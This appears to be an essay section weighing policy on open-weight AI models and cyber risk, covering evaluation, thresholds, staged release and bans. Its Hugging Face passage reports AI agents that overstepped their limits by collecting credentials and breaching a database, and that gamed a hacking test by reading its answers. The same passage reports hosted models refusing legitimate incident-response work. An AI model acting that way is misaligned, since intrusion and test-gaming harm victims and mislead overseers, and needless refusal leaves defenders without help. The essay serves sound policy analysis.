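In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access may move risk to places where fewer people can see it. Gomes expects users who lose access to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud companies and providers outside Western regulation. As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and the release of DeepSeek R1 by a Chinese company subject to American chip controls.

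These examples show that people evade hardware controls and that a foreign rival can make progress despite them. They are weaker evidence about whether a government can regulate its own developers before they publish. If China had told Z.ai to hold back GLM-5.3, nobody outside the company could have obtained the weights without stealing them. Another developer might have published a similar model a few months later, but even a short delay can help defenders.

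Gomes also points out that customers can undo the safety training of closed models whose developers offer fine-tuning, so a ban on open weights would leave that weakness in place. But the developer of a closed model can inspect the fine-tuning request and withdraw the altered model.

The argument about poorer countries is stronger. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that 30 of them offer the chips that AI needs. A country without such facilities can often run a smaller open-weight model on conventional servers. If developer states withheld weights to protect possible hacking victims, they would make other states more dependent on foreign companies. Limits on only the few most capable models would do much less of this damage, since those models need expensive hardware anyway.

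Gomes would prefer to build controls into AI chips, supported by an international body with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The chips could block or record large unverified jobs. This proposal is far from being put into practice, and older chips without the controls would remain in use for years.

Limiting open-weight release would do little against states that can build or steal models, beyond forcing them to spend time and money. Chinese intelligence could ask a domestic developer for a model that the public cannot download, and other states might steal one.

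But state-backed hackers do not always use the best tool their government could obtain. APT28 used a free programming model, and the Chinese groups that TeamT5 studied used open models for mundane tasks. Downloading a model costs almost nothing, whereas building one takes years and stealing one can fail or be discovered. Limits on release would probably matter most to governments that have skilled hackers but no leading AI developer. They would also matter to contractors and loosely supported groups without access to a government's best tools.

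A column published by Lawfare calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It predicts that everyone will eventually have a model like Mythos on their desktop, and argues that governments should concentrate on protecting computer systems. Better security helps protect against attackers whichever model they use, so governments should pursue it whether or not they limit releases. But it does not fully replace limits, because defenders need time to improve security and delaying a release could give them some.

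The machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of a large change. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view that such releases speed up existing trouble rather than create a new kind, but admitted he was nervous about it.

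A month or two is a short time to judge, particularly for espionage, which victims may take years to discover. Yet the lack of an obvious catastrophe weighs against the most alarming predictions, and a government that wants to restrict publication should have better evidence than a frightening benchmark result.

### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best-known example of an open-weight model helping defenders. The intruders were AI agents run by OpenAI, not by a foreign state. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

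*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how the agents uploaded a rigged dataset, collected credentials and reached a production database, where they read the answers to ExploitGym, a hacking test. Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring. To investigate, its security team had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, many of which contained real attack commands.

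Two hosted models, Claude Opus and Fable, blocked this work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs on the company's systems.

This is good evidence that an open-weight model can be useful in an emergency, when nobody has time to apply for special access. It also shows that keeping weights secret does not make a model safe, since nobody outside OpenAI could download the attacking model. According to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI*, the breach revived an argument in Washington over open-weight AI, with the US considering a ban.

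The episode is much weaker evidence against narrower limits. GLM-5.2 was already public, so a rule that applied only to more capable future models would have left it available. Closed models might have worked just as well if their developers had approved Hugging Face's security team in advance, though the team would have had to send the logs to another company. Hugging Face also has more AI hardware and expertise than most victims, and its business depends partly on open models. One successful investigation is not enough to show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall.

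### Comparing the options

Governments can choose from several measures to reduce the risk, most of which are still proposals or voluntary practices. The EU already requires evaluation of the most powerful models, but only for risks within the EU.

| Option | What it could stop | Who bears the burden | Can one state achieve it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | Publication of a model whose hacking skills nobody has measured | Developers of leading models | Yes for its own developers, but not for foreign ones |
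| Capability thresholds | The first open release at a dangerous level | Those developers, and defenders who wanted the model | Only until a developer elsewhere publishes a comparable model |
| Staged release | Attacks on flaws that defenders fix during the delay | Developers, and users without early access | Largely, if its own developer is the first to reach that level |
| Release without selected capabilities | Misuse of skills the model never learned | Defenders who need the same skills | Only until a complete model appears elsewhere |
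| Regulation of hosts only | Attacks that depend on a host within the state's reach | Hosts and their customers | Yes for its own hosts, but hackers can move |
| Bans on foreign models | Use of those models by people and companies in the state | Domestic businesses, researchers and defenders | Yes, but hackers abroad keep the models |

**Evaluation before release** is the easiest to defend as reasonable care, because a government that has never asked what a model can do can't judge whether to act. Tse and colleagues set out a procedure that a regulator could turn into a duty:

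1. Before training, estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards.
2. Before release, give testers full access and have them find the worst that a well-resourced attacker could make the model do.
3. Compare the result with existing tools and with both open and closed models.
4. Place the model in a green, yellow or red zone, which means full release, restricted or gradual release, or no release for now.
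5. Test again after any important change to the model or to the planned form of release.

Their framework covers only models near the frontier, so most developers would have nothing extra to do. They recommend outside audits and the most intensive tests for an open model that would exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for one well below that level. Compliance is voluntary, however, and the developer Z.ai helped write the rules for judging its own releases.

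**Capability thresholds** determine what happens after the tests. Tse and colleagues would set them lower for open models than for closed ones, because an open release reaches every kind of attacker at once and the developer cannot monitor them. They would also consider how well society could withstand the attacks, so a model that was unacceptable at first might become acceptable after defenders had improved their systems.

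It is hard to set the threshold above which release should be limited. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack once in ten attempts, so if the rule depended on whether a model can complete the attack, a tester who tried five times could reach a different result from one who tried twenty. A threshold also restricts only the developers it covers. Chinese companies made all the leading open-weight models in these tests, so an American threshold would currently achieve little, while a Chinese one could delay the most capable releases.

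**Staged release** gives defenders access first. Fasano and colleagues report that under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 was much shorter. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that selected security partners evaluated the model for two weeks before Z.ai published the weights under an MIT licence.

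Two weeks is enough to find flaws but often not to fix them everywhere. In 2021, tens of thousands of Exchange servers remained open to attack after Microsoft released its patch. Who gets early access also matters, because due diligence is a duty to other states. Early access for a few Chinese security companies would do little to protect a ministry in Kyiv or Bangkok. A developer state could ask its companies to include foreign emergency teams, or at least to tell them what the model can do and when it will be released. That would be the closest equivalent to the warning that Albania should have given the British ships, and it would be far less burdensome than a ban.

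**Release without selected capabilities** is hard to achieve for hacking, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, though it sounds like the best compromise. Tse and colleagues consider filtering the training data one of the most durable defences, but an attacker can still supply the missing information while using the model. Researchers have also tried to put selected skills into separate parts of a model that the developer can withhold, but only at small scale.

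A more modest limit would be to release open-weight models without special training in attacks. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. It could have published a version without that training and offered the stronger one to approved defenders. A model with ordinary programming skill would still be enough for malware like LAMEHUG.

**Regulating only hosts** leaves developers free to publish model weights and puts the duties on companies that can see or interrupt misuse. It would have applied to LAMEHUG, whose operators depended on a hosted model, but it cannot reach a group that runs the model privately. It fits the Corfu Channel duty best because the host state can know of a particular operation.

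**Bans on foreign models** are the hardest limits to justify by due diligence. An American ban on Chinese models would not remove them from computers in Russia or China, and hackers could use hosts in countries without a ban. A government may have other reasons for a ban, such as fear of hidden weaknesses in the models its own agencies use, but those reasons concern its own security, not its duty to foreign victims. A ban that covered private companies would also have deprived Hugging Face of GLM-5.2 in July, when the American models it had tried first did not work, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) points out.
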